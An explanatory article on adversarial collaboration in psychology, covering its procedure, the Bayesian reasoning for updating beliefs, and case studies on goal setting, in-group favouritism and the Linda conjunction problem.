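# Adversarial Collaboration: How Rival Researchers Test Their Disagreements Together

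## What an adversarial collaboration is and how it should change minds

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by researchers who hold opposing views on a question. The rivals design the test together and agree on what each possible result would mean before anyone sees the data. Psychologists have used the method most. Neuroscientists have since tried it on theories of consciousness, and in 2023 forecasters and AI specialists used a similar method to study the risk of an AI catastrophe.

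The first explicit adversarial collaboration seems to be a 1988 study of goal setting, according to McQueen and Müller (2026) in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*. Two teams who had obtained very different results in their own laboratories ran the deciding experiments together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later coined the name and worked out his own procedure without knowing of the 1988 study. Examples remain few. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) list 17 publications between 1988 and 2024, though they warn that the list probably omits unpublished projects and those that went by another name.

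### The quarrel it replaces

When researchers in the social sciences disagree, one normally publishes a critique of the other's paper, the other publishes a reply, and the critic publishes a rejoinder. Kahneman (2003), in *Experiences of Collaborative Research*, judged several such exchanges in his own career to be a waste of effort. Berger (2022), in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, quotes Kahneman's definition of his alternative, adversarial collaboration: "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research".

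Kahneman explained the complaint more fully in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. A typical critic, he said, caricatures a position, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature, and declares the whole position destroyed. Replies rarely concede anything. He called this "angry science" and disliked it so much that he stopped answering hostile papers, which his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky thought irresponsible.

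Civility is only one reason to use adversarial collaboration. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023), it differs from ordinary criticism in its timing. Ordinary criticism comes in peer review or published commentary, after the research is finished and the design can no longer be changed. Kahneman thought most of the trouble began at the design stage, because theorists unknowingly use their intuition to pick experiments that will probably support them. In a joint study, the other side pushes for experiments that could contradict their theories.

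Researchers preregister a study by filing a public, dated record of their predictions, methods and analyses before they see the data. Isch and colleagues argue that preregistration and data sharing make a study more transparent, but that a team whose members share an outlook may still choose a poor measure of what is in dispute.

The psychologist Lee Jussim disagrees with Kahneman about published criticism. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, a post in his newsletter Unsafe Science, he argues that publishing criticism is the best way to correct the record, and that new studies cannot correct some errors. One of his examples is a review article that said Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because they defended the status quo once in power. Data could not settle that dispute because it is about a definition. But Jussim has taken part in several adversarial collaborations and recommends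 them, so his objection is best read as a limit on where they apply.

### The steps

The rivals begin by finding a question on which they expect different observations. Isch and colleagues note that some conflicts disappear at this point because the two camps had used one word for different things, or different words for the same thing. Other disputes are real but lead to no difference that anyone can currently observe. For these disputes, McQueen and Müller offer a separate procedure, which they developed by criticising each other's theories in philosophy and the foundations of physics. The critic first states the strongest version of the theory he can, under its advocate's supervision, and then raises objections. The pair publish if the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising, or if the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument answers an objection.

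Where an experiment is possible, the rivals next agree on an arbiter, a neutral person whom both sides trust. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) give the fullest description of the job in an eight-point protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, which they wrote after a sometimes unpleasant project in which Mellers arbitrated between the other two. They recommend an arbiter when the theoretical differences are deep or the laboratories work very differently. The arbiter coordinates the project, referees disagreements, collects and controls the data, and has the casting vote on where to publish. If one rival refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other, so a rival who dislikes the result cannot bury it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has promoted the method, told Berger that the ideal arrangement has a powerful central authority who can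 press both parties to be reasonable. His colleague Cory Clark, who was then running ten such projects, relied mostly on gentle persuasion.

Then the rivals write down their predictions. Under the 2001 protocol, each side also states in advance how it would interpret an outcome that went against it. The arbiter keeps a record of these statements in case anyone later misremembers what they said. Kahneman found a lot of notetaking was necessary.

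The rivals must also agree which results would count against whom. Clark calls these the "conditions of falsifiability". As she described them to Berger, each side need only name a possible finding that would make it at least slightly modify its view. McQueen and Müller argue that this commitment distinguishes an adversarial collaboration from an ordinary attempt to decide between two theories. Sometimes the commitment is a number. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a project with proponents, critics and an impartial referee, the proponents set 20% in advance as the level of student support for restrictions that they would regard as a problem, and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary.

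Preregistration makes these private commitments public. The 2001 protocol did not include it and relied on the arbiter's notes instead. Kahneman later described combining adversarial collaboration with preregistration as particularly useful, partly because a preregistered team has to treat any unexpected later finding as a hypothesis rather than an established result.

Neutral people then collect the data. In a small psychology project, the arbiter may do this alone. The large consciousness projects used neutral laboratories, and Kahneman had heard that some of the theorists found it disconcerting to give up control.

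Finally, the rivals publish together. Under the 2001 protocol, the arbiter can write the introduction, the results and a statement of what everyone accepts. Each rival then adds a separate discussion of a length fixed beforehand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, Kahneman called the convention that co-authors must agree "nonsensical" and thought it produced weaker papers.

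Mellers and colleagues added rules that reflect experience with the process. The rivals accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment afterwards. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication. They also set deadlines, because delays cause discord.

### Why a failed prediction need not refute a theory

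The allowance for further experiments came from experience. Decades before the Edge lecture, Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying together. He would design an experiment and get her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it was entirely compatible with her view. When she eventually designed a test of his theory and the result went her way, he did the same to her. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of an unwelcome result.

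Kahneman's explanation is that people easily reason from a theory to its implications, but getting from the theory to a result it seems to exclude takes an extra step in the argument. Before the experiment, theorists have little reason to look for that step, so they provisionally concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it and find the step. Kahneman insisted that they do this in good faith. They believe their only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment proved nothing.

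They have a partial logical defense. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, sets out the standard argument, which goes back to the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A theory's core claims yield a testable prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as premises about what a measurement measures. If the prediction fails, at least one of the claims or assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

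Kahneman's dispute with Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec about regret is a simple case. He had claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec then found that old people spend far more time regretting what they had not done. That finding refutes his claim only if people spend more time on regrets that hurt more, and Kahneman rejected that assumption. He replied that old people's regrets are wistful, almost pleasant. The three ran an experiment together and found that delayed regret is mostly wistful but can be intense, so in Kahneman's words "everyone was wrong".

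A theorist who blames an auxiliary assumption may therefore be rational. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, on whose work Negro builds, expected scientists to protect the core of a theory and revise the assumptions around it. In his account, a research programme is progressive if the revised theory makes new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating otherwise. Judging this takes more than one experiment, which gives a stubborn theorist a good deal of room to keep defending the theory.

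An experiment leaves the most room for interpretation when it tests a theory only indirectly. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a report from one of the consciousness collaborations, explains that when a team designs an experiment around one theory, the others may need auxiliary assumptions to yield any prediction, and their proponents have little confidence in those predictions.

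### What the arithmetic requires

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue that too strict a concern with falsifying theories has held the method back in neuroscience. They would have each study add to a running tally of evidence, which lets an informative but indecisive experiment count for something. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Then:

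*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

In a simple example, rival A gives theory T a probability of 80% and rival B gives it 20%. Each gives the rest to a single competing theory. They run an experiment and get a result that both consider four times as probable under T as under the competitor. A's odds on T rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 16/17 or about 94%, and B's rise from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 44. A second independent result of the same strength would raise A to about 98% and B to 80%, and a third would raise B to about 94%.

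Suppose that B thinks the result equally probable under either theory. B's likelihood ratio is then 1, so B stays at 20% while A still climbs to 94%. The experiment has widened the gap between them to 74 points, and repeating the experiment would widen the gap further. Both rivals have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what the evidence means, and more of the same evidence won't help until they settle that. Rivals who agree on what the evidence means will converge even from distant starting points, though it may take several studies. The psychologist Robert Logie, in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023), thinks that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade.

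Doubt about an auxiliary assumption affects the same ratio. Suppose T and its auxiliary assumption together give the predicted result a probability of 80%, the competitor gives it 20%, and the result fails to appear. If A was sure of the assumption, the failure is four times as probable under the competitor as under T, and A's confidence in T falls from 80% to 50%. If A instead gave the assumption an even chance, and thinks that without it T makes the failure as probable as the competitor does, the failure has a probability of 50% under T and 80% under the competitor. A's confidence in T then falls only to about 71%. A mostly blames the assumption, whose probability if T is true falls from 50% to 20%. Both responses are honest, but A cannot fairly agree to the first set of figures before the experiment and switch to the second afterwards, which is roughly what Kahneman and Treisman kept doing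 to each other.

Unlike the two-theory example, real disputes often involve more than two theories, and a result can favour T over its named competitor by four to one without favouring T over a third theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when the result would be very probable if the hypothesis were true and very improbable if it were false. Negro gives the 1919 eclipse expeditions as an example of a severe test. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's implied 0.87; the expeditions reported 1.98 and 1.61. Negro doubts that the first big consciousness experiment was severe, because theories outside the test make some of the same predictions, but he still thinks it was informative.

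### Settling the facts, moving the rivals, moving the onlookers

A joint study can succeed in several ways. It may settle the factual dispute, so that the rivals agree on what happens and under which conditions, even if they still hold different theories. It may change the rivals' views, as it changed B's in the first example. Or it may change the views of other researchers, students and funders, who have to decide which line of work to trust.

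These outcomes need not occur together. Mellers and colleagues reported that they still disagreed at the end of their collaboration, but they did not regard this as failure. They would judge a collaboration by its surprising results, the quality of the discussion and the testable hypotheses it produces. Changes in the rivals' views are also hard to measure. Under the 2001 protocol, each side identifies results that would change its mind "at least to some extent" but does not have to put a number on the change, so readers usually have to work out from the separate discussions how much anyone's views have changed.

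Kahneman believed that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters, so he put his hopes in the onlookers. He said that it eventually becomes obvious to everyone, except perhaps the theorist, whether a theory is progressing or degenerating. His example was behavioural priming, research that had claimed, for instance, that people walk more slowly after an experimenter leads them to think of old age. Ordinary failed replications discredited much of that work, without any joint study. The researchers never conceded, by Kahneman's account, but graduate students learned not to bet their job prospects on a priming study.

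## Goal setting (1988) and in-group favouritism (2018): opposite results from similar experiments

Some disputes begin with conflicting results rather than theories. One laboratory finds an effect, another runs what looks like the same experiment and finds nothing, and each has reason to suspect that the other made a mistake. A joint study suits these disputes well because the rivals can start by comparing what they did.

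### Participation in goal setting

The 1988 dispute was about whether managers should let people help set their own goals. Gary Latham, who did many of his experiments in workplaces in the United States and Canada, had found that taking part made no substantial difference to people's commitment or performance. In a 1978 field study of engineers and scientists, he and two colleagues found that people accepted assigned goals as readily as goals they had helped to set. They concluded that participation mattered only when it led people to aim higher. Miriam Erez, working in Israel, had found in her experiments that discussing a goal in a group raised people's commitment and performance.

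Latham and Erez both knew the psychologist Edwin Locke, who agreed to be the arbiter. According to Glen Farrelly's blog essay *Exemplary Antagonism* (2010), Locke said that he rarely had to intervene and never in a significant way. In the late 1970s, Locke and David Schweiger had argued that participation is irrelevant if something else gets people to commit to specific, hard goals. That was closer to Latham's position than to Erez's, but Erez trusted Locke.

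Christopher Castille describes the next steps in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham and Erez each went through the other's studies. Then, with Locke present, they listed every difference that might explain the results, starting with five and adding more as they went on. They could not have found some of these differences by reading alone, because journal articles leave out much of what an experimenter says and does.

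One of these differences was in the instructions to subjects who had no say in their goal. Latham's experimenters thanked them for taking part, told them which company had employed the researchers and why, and added: "This goal is difficult but attainable." Erez's experimenters told subjects what score to reach and how many minutes they had. The rivals called the first approach "tell and sell" and the second "tell".

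Latham and Erez planned two experiments, agreed to run two more if necessary, and ended up needing all four. Each rival designed two, and the later designs built on the earlier results. Research assistants ran the sessions at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. In *Resolving scientific disputes by the joint design of crucial experiments by the antagonists*, Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) concluded that the instructions were the main reason for the conflict. The table combines their conclusion with Castille's account of the other differences.

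| Difference between the laboratories | Effect in the joint experiments |
|---|---|
| Assigned goals: brief instruction (Erez) or friendly explanation (Latham) | Main reason for the conflict |
| Task: less important (Erez) or more important (Latham) | Little or none |
| Participation: group of five or six (Erez) or one subject with a supervisor or experimenter (Latham) | Little or none |
| Cultural values: Israel (Erez) or North America (Latham) | Little or none |
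| Two-phase design, which Erez used to vary the difficulty of the goal | Little or none |
| Difficulty of the goal | Commitment only |
| Setting a personal goal before receiving another | Commitment only |
| Instructions that build subjects' confidence in their ability | Commitment only |
| Instructions to reject a goal one disagrees with | Commitment only |

Some simple algebra shows how the instructions could produce opposite findings about participation. Let *P* be average performance when people help set the goal, *T* their performance after a bare "tell" and *S* their performance after "tell and sell". Erez measured *P − T* and Latham measured *P − S*. If participation worked equally well in both laboratories, the gap between their findings is:

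*(P − T) − (P − S) = S − T*

This is the effect of explaining an assigned goal, and it does not involve participation. When *S* is about as high as *P*, Latham finds no benefit from participation and Erez finds one. Both measured correctly, but they compared participation with different alternatives.

Another feature of Erez's design favoured participation. Her experimenters gave the confidence-building instructions only to the subjects who took part in setting goals, so comparing them with the others mixed the effect of having a say with the effect of encouragement. The personal goals may have caused a similar problem. Half of her subjects chose a goal for themselves before the experimenters gave them another, and these subjects were less committed to the second goal. The rivals suspected that these subjects felt misled, especially when the new goal was very high.

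The rivals agreed that a manager who explains an assigned goal can do as well as one who invites participation. Erez conceded more than Latham, because she lost her evidence that participation is especially motivating. Her data still stood, though, because the joint paper attributed the conflict to specific procedures, and neither rival had to say that the other's experiments were wrong. Each wrote a separate comment at the end, and Castille notes that they did not entirely resolve their disagreements. They also disclosed mistakes made in running the experiments, something he considers almost unique in a journal article.

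Castille and Farrelly agree on the performance result but differ on commitment. Castille reports that "tell and sell" matched participation on both measures, while Farrelly reads the paper as showing that participation still raises commitment. According to the joint paper's own summary, differences in procedure explain the earlier conflicting results on both measures, which fits Castille's reading better.

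Farrelly also argues that Latham had never studied participation in the usual sense, because one subject facing a superior differs from five equals talking. That is a fair criticism of the word "participation", but it does not explain the conflict, since the joint experiments found that group discussion made little or no difference. His doubts about how far the results extend are harder to answer, because the subjects were business students who took part for course credit, and the tasks were short. Both universities were American, so the experiments also could not directly compare Israelis with North Americans, even though cultural difference was one of the five original explanations.

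Latham called the project "science at its best". Locke was struck by how many procedures can differ between two people who believe they are studying the same thing. Erez, in a 1992 reflection that Farrelly quotes, explained that researchers miss these differences because they work inside one context and have nothing to compare it with until they work with a rival from another laboratory.

### The priority erratum

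The Academy of Management named the 1988 paper the year's outstanding publication in organisational behaviour, and a 1992 book, *Doing Exemplary Research*, reprinted it. Even so, when Kahneman and his co-authors published their own joint study in July 2001, on how people judge probabilities, they presented adversarial collaboration as a new method for resolving scientific debate.

Locke wrote to correct them. In November the journal printed an erratum by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in which they accepted that the method, "though good, is not new". They thanked Locke for the reference and apologised to him, Latham and Erez. Kahneman said in his Edge lecture that he had first experienced the method about forty years earlier, in his experiments with Treisman. That puts it in the early 1980s, before the goal-setting study, but those experiments had no arbiter. Latham, Erez and Locke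 were the first to set out the procedure in print and recommend it to others.

### Favouring an arbitrary group

The second dispute concerns one of the best-known findings in social psychology. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each child privately which group they were in. The children thought the groups reflected their answers, but the researchers had assigned them at random. When the children divided money between anonymous others, they favoured members of their own group, the in-group, over members of the other, the out-group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the design removed any history of conflict, personal contact or selfish interest, and the favouritism appeared anyway.

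The finding held up in many laboratories. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) cite a 1992 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found a reliable in-group preference of moderate size. One laboratory's failure to find it therefore needed explaining. Norbert Kerr, Xiaoyan Ao, Michael Hogg and Jianning Zhang, whose earlier studies had produced conflicting results, tested three possible moderators, which are conditions that change the size of an effect. A moderator is hidden when nobody has recognised that it matters.

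Kerr (2017) deposited the data and described the design in *Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration*. Two possible moderators were whether students did the task alone or with others present, and whether their instructions were spoken or written. Country was a third, because the team drew its 412 students from one American and one Australian university.

The team randomly assigned the students to groups and asked them to divide points between members of the two groups. They used Tajfel's matrices, which are tables with two rows and 13 columns. Each column lists the points that an in-group member and an out-group member would get, and the student picks one column. Suppose the columns run from 7 points for the in-group member and 1 for the out-group member, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. A student who wants the most for the in-group member, or the most in total, picks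 the last column. One who cares about fairness picks the middle. A student who picks the first column gives the in-group member 12 points fewer than possible in order to put that person 6 points ahead of the out-group member, which is the behaviour that made Tajfel's result famous.

A single choice can reflect several motives, since the last column attracts both generous students and those who want the most for their own side. Kerr's team used 12 matrices and calculated "pull scores", which estimate how strongly one motive draws students away from another. Three of the scores measured favouritism. One set the wish to maximise the difference between the groups against the wish to maximise in-group and total profit. Afterwards the students reported whether they had noticed others present, how they felt about the people they were paying, and what strategy they had used. If a procedure mattered,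 the team could use these answers to look for reasons why.

An experimenter can assign crowding and instructions but not nationality, and American and Australian students may also differ in their courses, lecturers or familiarity with experiments. A difference between the two samples would therefore be weaker evidence for an effect of culture than a difference between written and spoken instructions would be for an effect of instructions.

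The sample was also too small to reliably detect a subtle effect of procedures in combination, though it could reveal a moderate effect of any one procedure. If the students divided evenly on each factor, there were about 206 on each side, which gave the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If written instructions mattered only for students working alone, say, the difference among those students would have to be about twice as large for the team to have the same chance of detecting the combination.

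In his title for the project, Kerr credits it with "discovering hidden moderators", so he regarded the conflict as a disagreement over when the effect occurs rather than whether it exists. The paper appeared in 2018, but the students took part in September and October 1993, eight years before Kahneman's team published its protocol.

Later work supports the idea that favouritism depends on the conditions of the experiment. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, describes the simplest form of the experiment as one with isolated individuals, so having other people present already departs from it. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that a review by Emily Pechar and Rachel Kranton found two consistent influences. Favouritism grows when group membership is more prominent, for example when people believe they chose their group. It also grows when experimenters prime loyalty or competition, and shrinks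 when they stress equality.

Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Americans showed more in-group bias than Japanese participants, and a 2025 study in which Rima-Maria Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in all 20 countries they tested, though its strength varied. The 20-country study is more useful for the original dispute because it suggests that culture alone is unlikely to eliminate the effect in an American or Australian laboratory, though culture could still change its size. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) have registered a further cross-cultural test, which also compares favouritism towards an arbitrary group with favouritism towards a cousin or a fellow national.

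### When a hidden moderator is an excuse

Both collaborations turned an unstated habit of each laboratory into a variable. An experimenter who always explains goals kindly, or always seats people together, cannot learn from their own data whether that matters, because they have nothing to compare it with. Once the rivals have identified the habit, they can run both versions and keep everything else the same. Isch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huber and others as evidence that researchers' design choices can even produce effects in opposite directions.

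But a researcher can blame a hidden moderator for any failed replication, just as a theorist can blame an auxiliary assumption for any failed prediction. Chance alone produces many conflicts. Suppose an effect is real and two laboratories each have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with identical procedures, one will find it and the other will miss it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Researchers who look for a difference to explain such a conflict will find many, but none will be relevant. Chance was a less likely explanation for the conflict between Latham and Erez, because each had several studies with consistent results.

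The Many Labs project, in which more than 30 laboratories ran the same set of studies, found no evidence that hidden moderators explain failures to replicate. It concluded that they play a large role in studies that replicate successfully, but Simonsohn (2017) disputes this in *"Many Labs" Overestimated The Importance of Hidden Moderators*. These results count against the habit of blaming unnamed local conditions for failed replications. They count less against Latham and Erez's explanation, because the Many Labs teams deliberately followed the same procedures, whereas Latham and Erez had been giving their subjects different instructions for years.

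## The Linda problem (2001): Kahneman and Hertwig on frequency formats

Latham and Erez explained their conflicting results by comparing what they did in the laboratory. Ralph Hertwig, by contrast, got the same result when he repeated one of Daniel Kahneman's experiments. He and Kahneman disagreed about why people make a certain error in judging probability, and Hertwig doubted that many of those people were making an error.

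The error shows up in a problem about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

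Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 10 can be feminist bank tellers, and fewer if any of the 10 are not feminists. This is the conjunction rule: for any two claims A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people answer by resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda is more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller, so the longer description seems more probable. They also considered whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. To test this, they asked 119 new students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave the students no reason to read it that way.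 Even so, 82% rated the longer description as more likely.

### Hertwig's objections

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist with whom Hertwig studied and often worked, argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most such "errors" do not violate probability theory, in part because a question about a single person differs from a question about how often something happens. Kahneman and Tversky took him to mean that frequency questions remove every such illusion. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer denied this and said that his models predict when frequency judgments are valid and when they are not.

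Asking for frequencies reduced errors. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that the error rate on a question about men's age and heart attacks fell from 65% to 25% when they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage". Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Nobody gave a higher number for the second group. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that "probable" can mean "conceivable" in ordinary speech, while "how many" has a clearer meaning.

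Kahneman and Tversky had a different explanation. A person who estimates both categories can see that one includes the other, and counting makes this easier to see. In 1996 they therefore gave the two questions to separate groups of students. Students who estimated "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average than those who estimated "bank tellers". Psychologists call this difference between groups a conjunction effect. It does not show that any one student broke the rule, since no student answered both questions.

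Hertwig objected that "and" can refer to a union, meaning everyone in either category, as in "We invited friends and colleagues to the party." The conjunction rule applies only to an intersection, the people who belong to both categories. If some students had counted all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, they were right to give a larger number.

He tested this in Munich by asking three groups of 30 students to estimate how many of 1,000 women fit given descriptions. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the "and" version, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning he intended. The objection does not apply to the 85% result from 1983, because that question was about one woman who "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".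 Hertwig acknowledged this in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (2008), written with Benz and Krauss.

### One phrase in dispute

Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe that his students had misread it. He also thought "who are" was a poor test, because the phrase strongly suggests that the speaker means the intersection. Hertwig then offered "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is awkward English but follows the 1983 wording, and Kahneman accepted it.

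| Phrase | Kahneman's prediction | Hertwig's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | Effect, because people picture a typical feminist bank teller | Effect, because some people read a union |
| "and are" | Effect | No effect |
| "who are" | No effect | No effect |

Kahneman also predicted an effect for "feminist bank tellers", which has no connecting word to misread.

Kahneman recalled that he and Hertwig needed an arbiter because they both really wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They chose Barbara Mellers, then at Ohio State University, who collected the data. The three designed the first experiment together and agreed that Kahneman and Hertwig could each add one more study afterward.

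### The three experiments

Each student read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted one description, which varied between groups. The students also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family who had gone to Asia to learn crafts. The likely category for James was artists and the unlikely one was Republicans. A conjunction effect meant that the average estimate was significantly higher for the combined description than for the unlikely category alone. The table gives the main averages from Mellers and colleagues, with an asterisk for each conjunction effect.

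| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Linda: "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |
| James: artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
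| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7* | 22.9* |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4* |
| James: "who are" | 26.5 | 24.0 | not tested |

The fillers were extra categories that the students also estimated. In Experiment 1, about 108 Ohio State students per group estimated one target and one filler, which was "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James. The Linda results supported Kahneman for "and are" and for "feminist bank tellers", where the average estimate was 32.3. The results for "who are" contradicted both men. The James problem showed no effect with any phrase, even "and".

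The team suspected that the filler items had affected the results. Students estimated that 55.3 out of 100 people like James were unemployed, well above their estimate for artists, and their estimates for artists and Republicans differed by only 12 points. The corresponding gap for Linda was 33.5 points. Hertwig used his extra study to repeat the experiment without fillers, with about 96 students per group.

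Without fillers, the effect remained with "and" but disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases. The average for "and are" was 21.8, almost the same as the 21.4 for bank tellers. A third sketch, adapted from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, showed the same pattern.

Kahneman suspected that students think analytically about a description they see in isolation but rely on resemblance when they have to weigh it against another category. For his extra study, he used five filler categories, such as psychiatric social workers and insurance people, and told students to rank all the categories before estimating numbers. Experiment 3 had only about 40 Berkeley students per group, but the conjunction effect returned with both "and" and "and are", for Linda and for James.

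All three experiments asked for frequencies, so a frequency format by itself does not remove the conjunction effect. Clearer wording does not remove it by itself either, since "and are" produced an effect whenever "and" did and fillers were present. The effect disappeared only when the problem combined frequencies, clearer wording and no fillers.

### What each side made of it

The rivals agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, and that comparison makes the effect more likely. No one had told the students that their answers should add up to 100, yet about two thirds of those in Experiment 1 gave answers that did, compared with only one third in Munich. In both studies, the effect was more common among students whose answers added up to 100.

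Hertwig argued that the effect had reappeared in Experiment 3 because the fillers lowered the average estimate for bank tellers. That average fell from 21.4 in Experiment 2 to 14.3 in Experiment 3, while the average for "and are" hardly changed. He concluded that an experimenter could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. He admitted that the ambiguity of "and" seemed to matter less when fillers were present, but he thought it explained Experiment 2 well.

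Kahneman thought the first and last experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation, because "and are" had behaved just like "and". The result without fillers completely surprised him. He argued that people normally think in prototypes, and that students who saw only one description had paid enough attention to notice that "and are" narrows the group. He admitted that this explanation was after the fact, and proposed ways to test it. For instance, distracting the students or putting them in a good mood should bring the effect back, and having them read the question aloud should weaken it.

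The results for the disputed phrase, "and are", were evenly split. Excluding the James sketch in Experiment 1, where "and" had no effect either, there were six tests of the phrase, counting the third sketch. Kahneman's prediction was correct in all three tests that used fillers, and Hertwig's in all three that did not. Neither had foreseen that the result would depend on fillers.

Kahneman also argued that nobody could have read "and" as a union in Experiment 2, because nobody had done so in the other experiments. This is the weakest step in his case, since the fillers may have changed how students handled the question. Hertwig's reading is plausible for Linda. Suppose that students who read an intersection gave 21.8, the "and are" average, and that students who read a union gave between 47.7, the figure for feminists alone, and 69.1, the figure for feminists and bank tellers added together.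 The observed 30.4 would then mean that between 18% and 33% of students read a union. For James, the same calculation gives between 51% and 90%, which is much harder to believe.

Kahneman had suggested checking people's interpretations directly by asking them to mark a diagram of two overlapping circles. Hertwig and colleagues did this in Berlin, without fillers. Of the 59 people who estimated "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 (24%) shaded the union. Those 14 gave an average estimate of 59 out of 100, while the other 45 averaged 10, not significantly more than the 7 that a separate group gave for bank tellers. A reviewer wondered whether people had shaded the diagram to justify their estimates. Hertwig and colleagues answered that people who had given only one estimate had no inconsistency to cover up.

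The rivals had found the right question to ask about "and", but the disagreement continued. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) disputed both the Berlin argument and the evidence for it. They ran two new experiments that used the same procedure to check how people read "and", and reported results that contradicted the Berlin data.

### The 2021 replication

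Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study in a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. Separate groups saw the likely category, the unlikely category, or the two joined by "and" or "and are". The experiment had no filler items, so its design was closest to the one whose results had favored Hertwig.

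For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "and" and 19.6 for "and are". Both phrases raised estimates by a moderate amount, about half a standard deviation. The data were about 13 times more probable if the two phrases were equivalent than if "and" led to higher estimates than "and are". Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that the Linda results supported Kahneman.

These results support his original prediction but are hard to reconcile with his explanation of Experiment 2. If people who see one description in isolation notice that "and are" narrows the group, the effect should have vanished here too. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the two results are 9 points apart and the 2001 estimate had a margin of error of about 6 points. The "and are" average was close to the one in Experiment 2, but the average for bank tellers had fallen by more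 than half. That was a bigger drop than when Kahneman added fillers, and this time there were no fillers to explain it.

The replication is also weaker evidence against the union reading than its title implies, because nobody asked the participants how they had read the phrase. Suppose that 24% read "and" as a union, as in Berlin, and gave the 58.4 that others gave for feminists alone. The remaining 76% would then have averaged about 6, below the figure for bank tellers, and the union reading would explain the whole effect. The case against this explanation depends on the assumption that "and are" rules out a union. Hertwig made that assumption himself, so the result counts against him, but a critic who doubts it can still doubt the conclusion.

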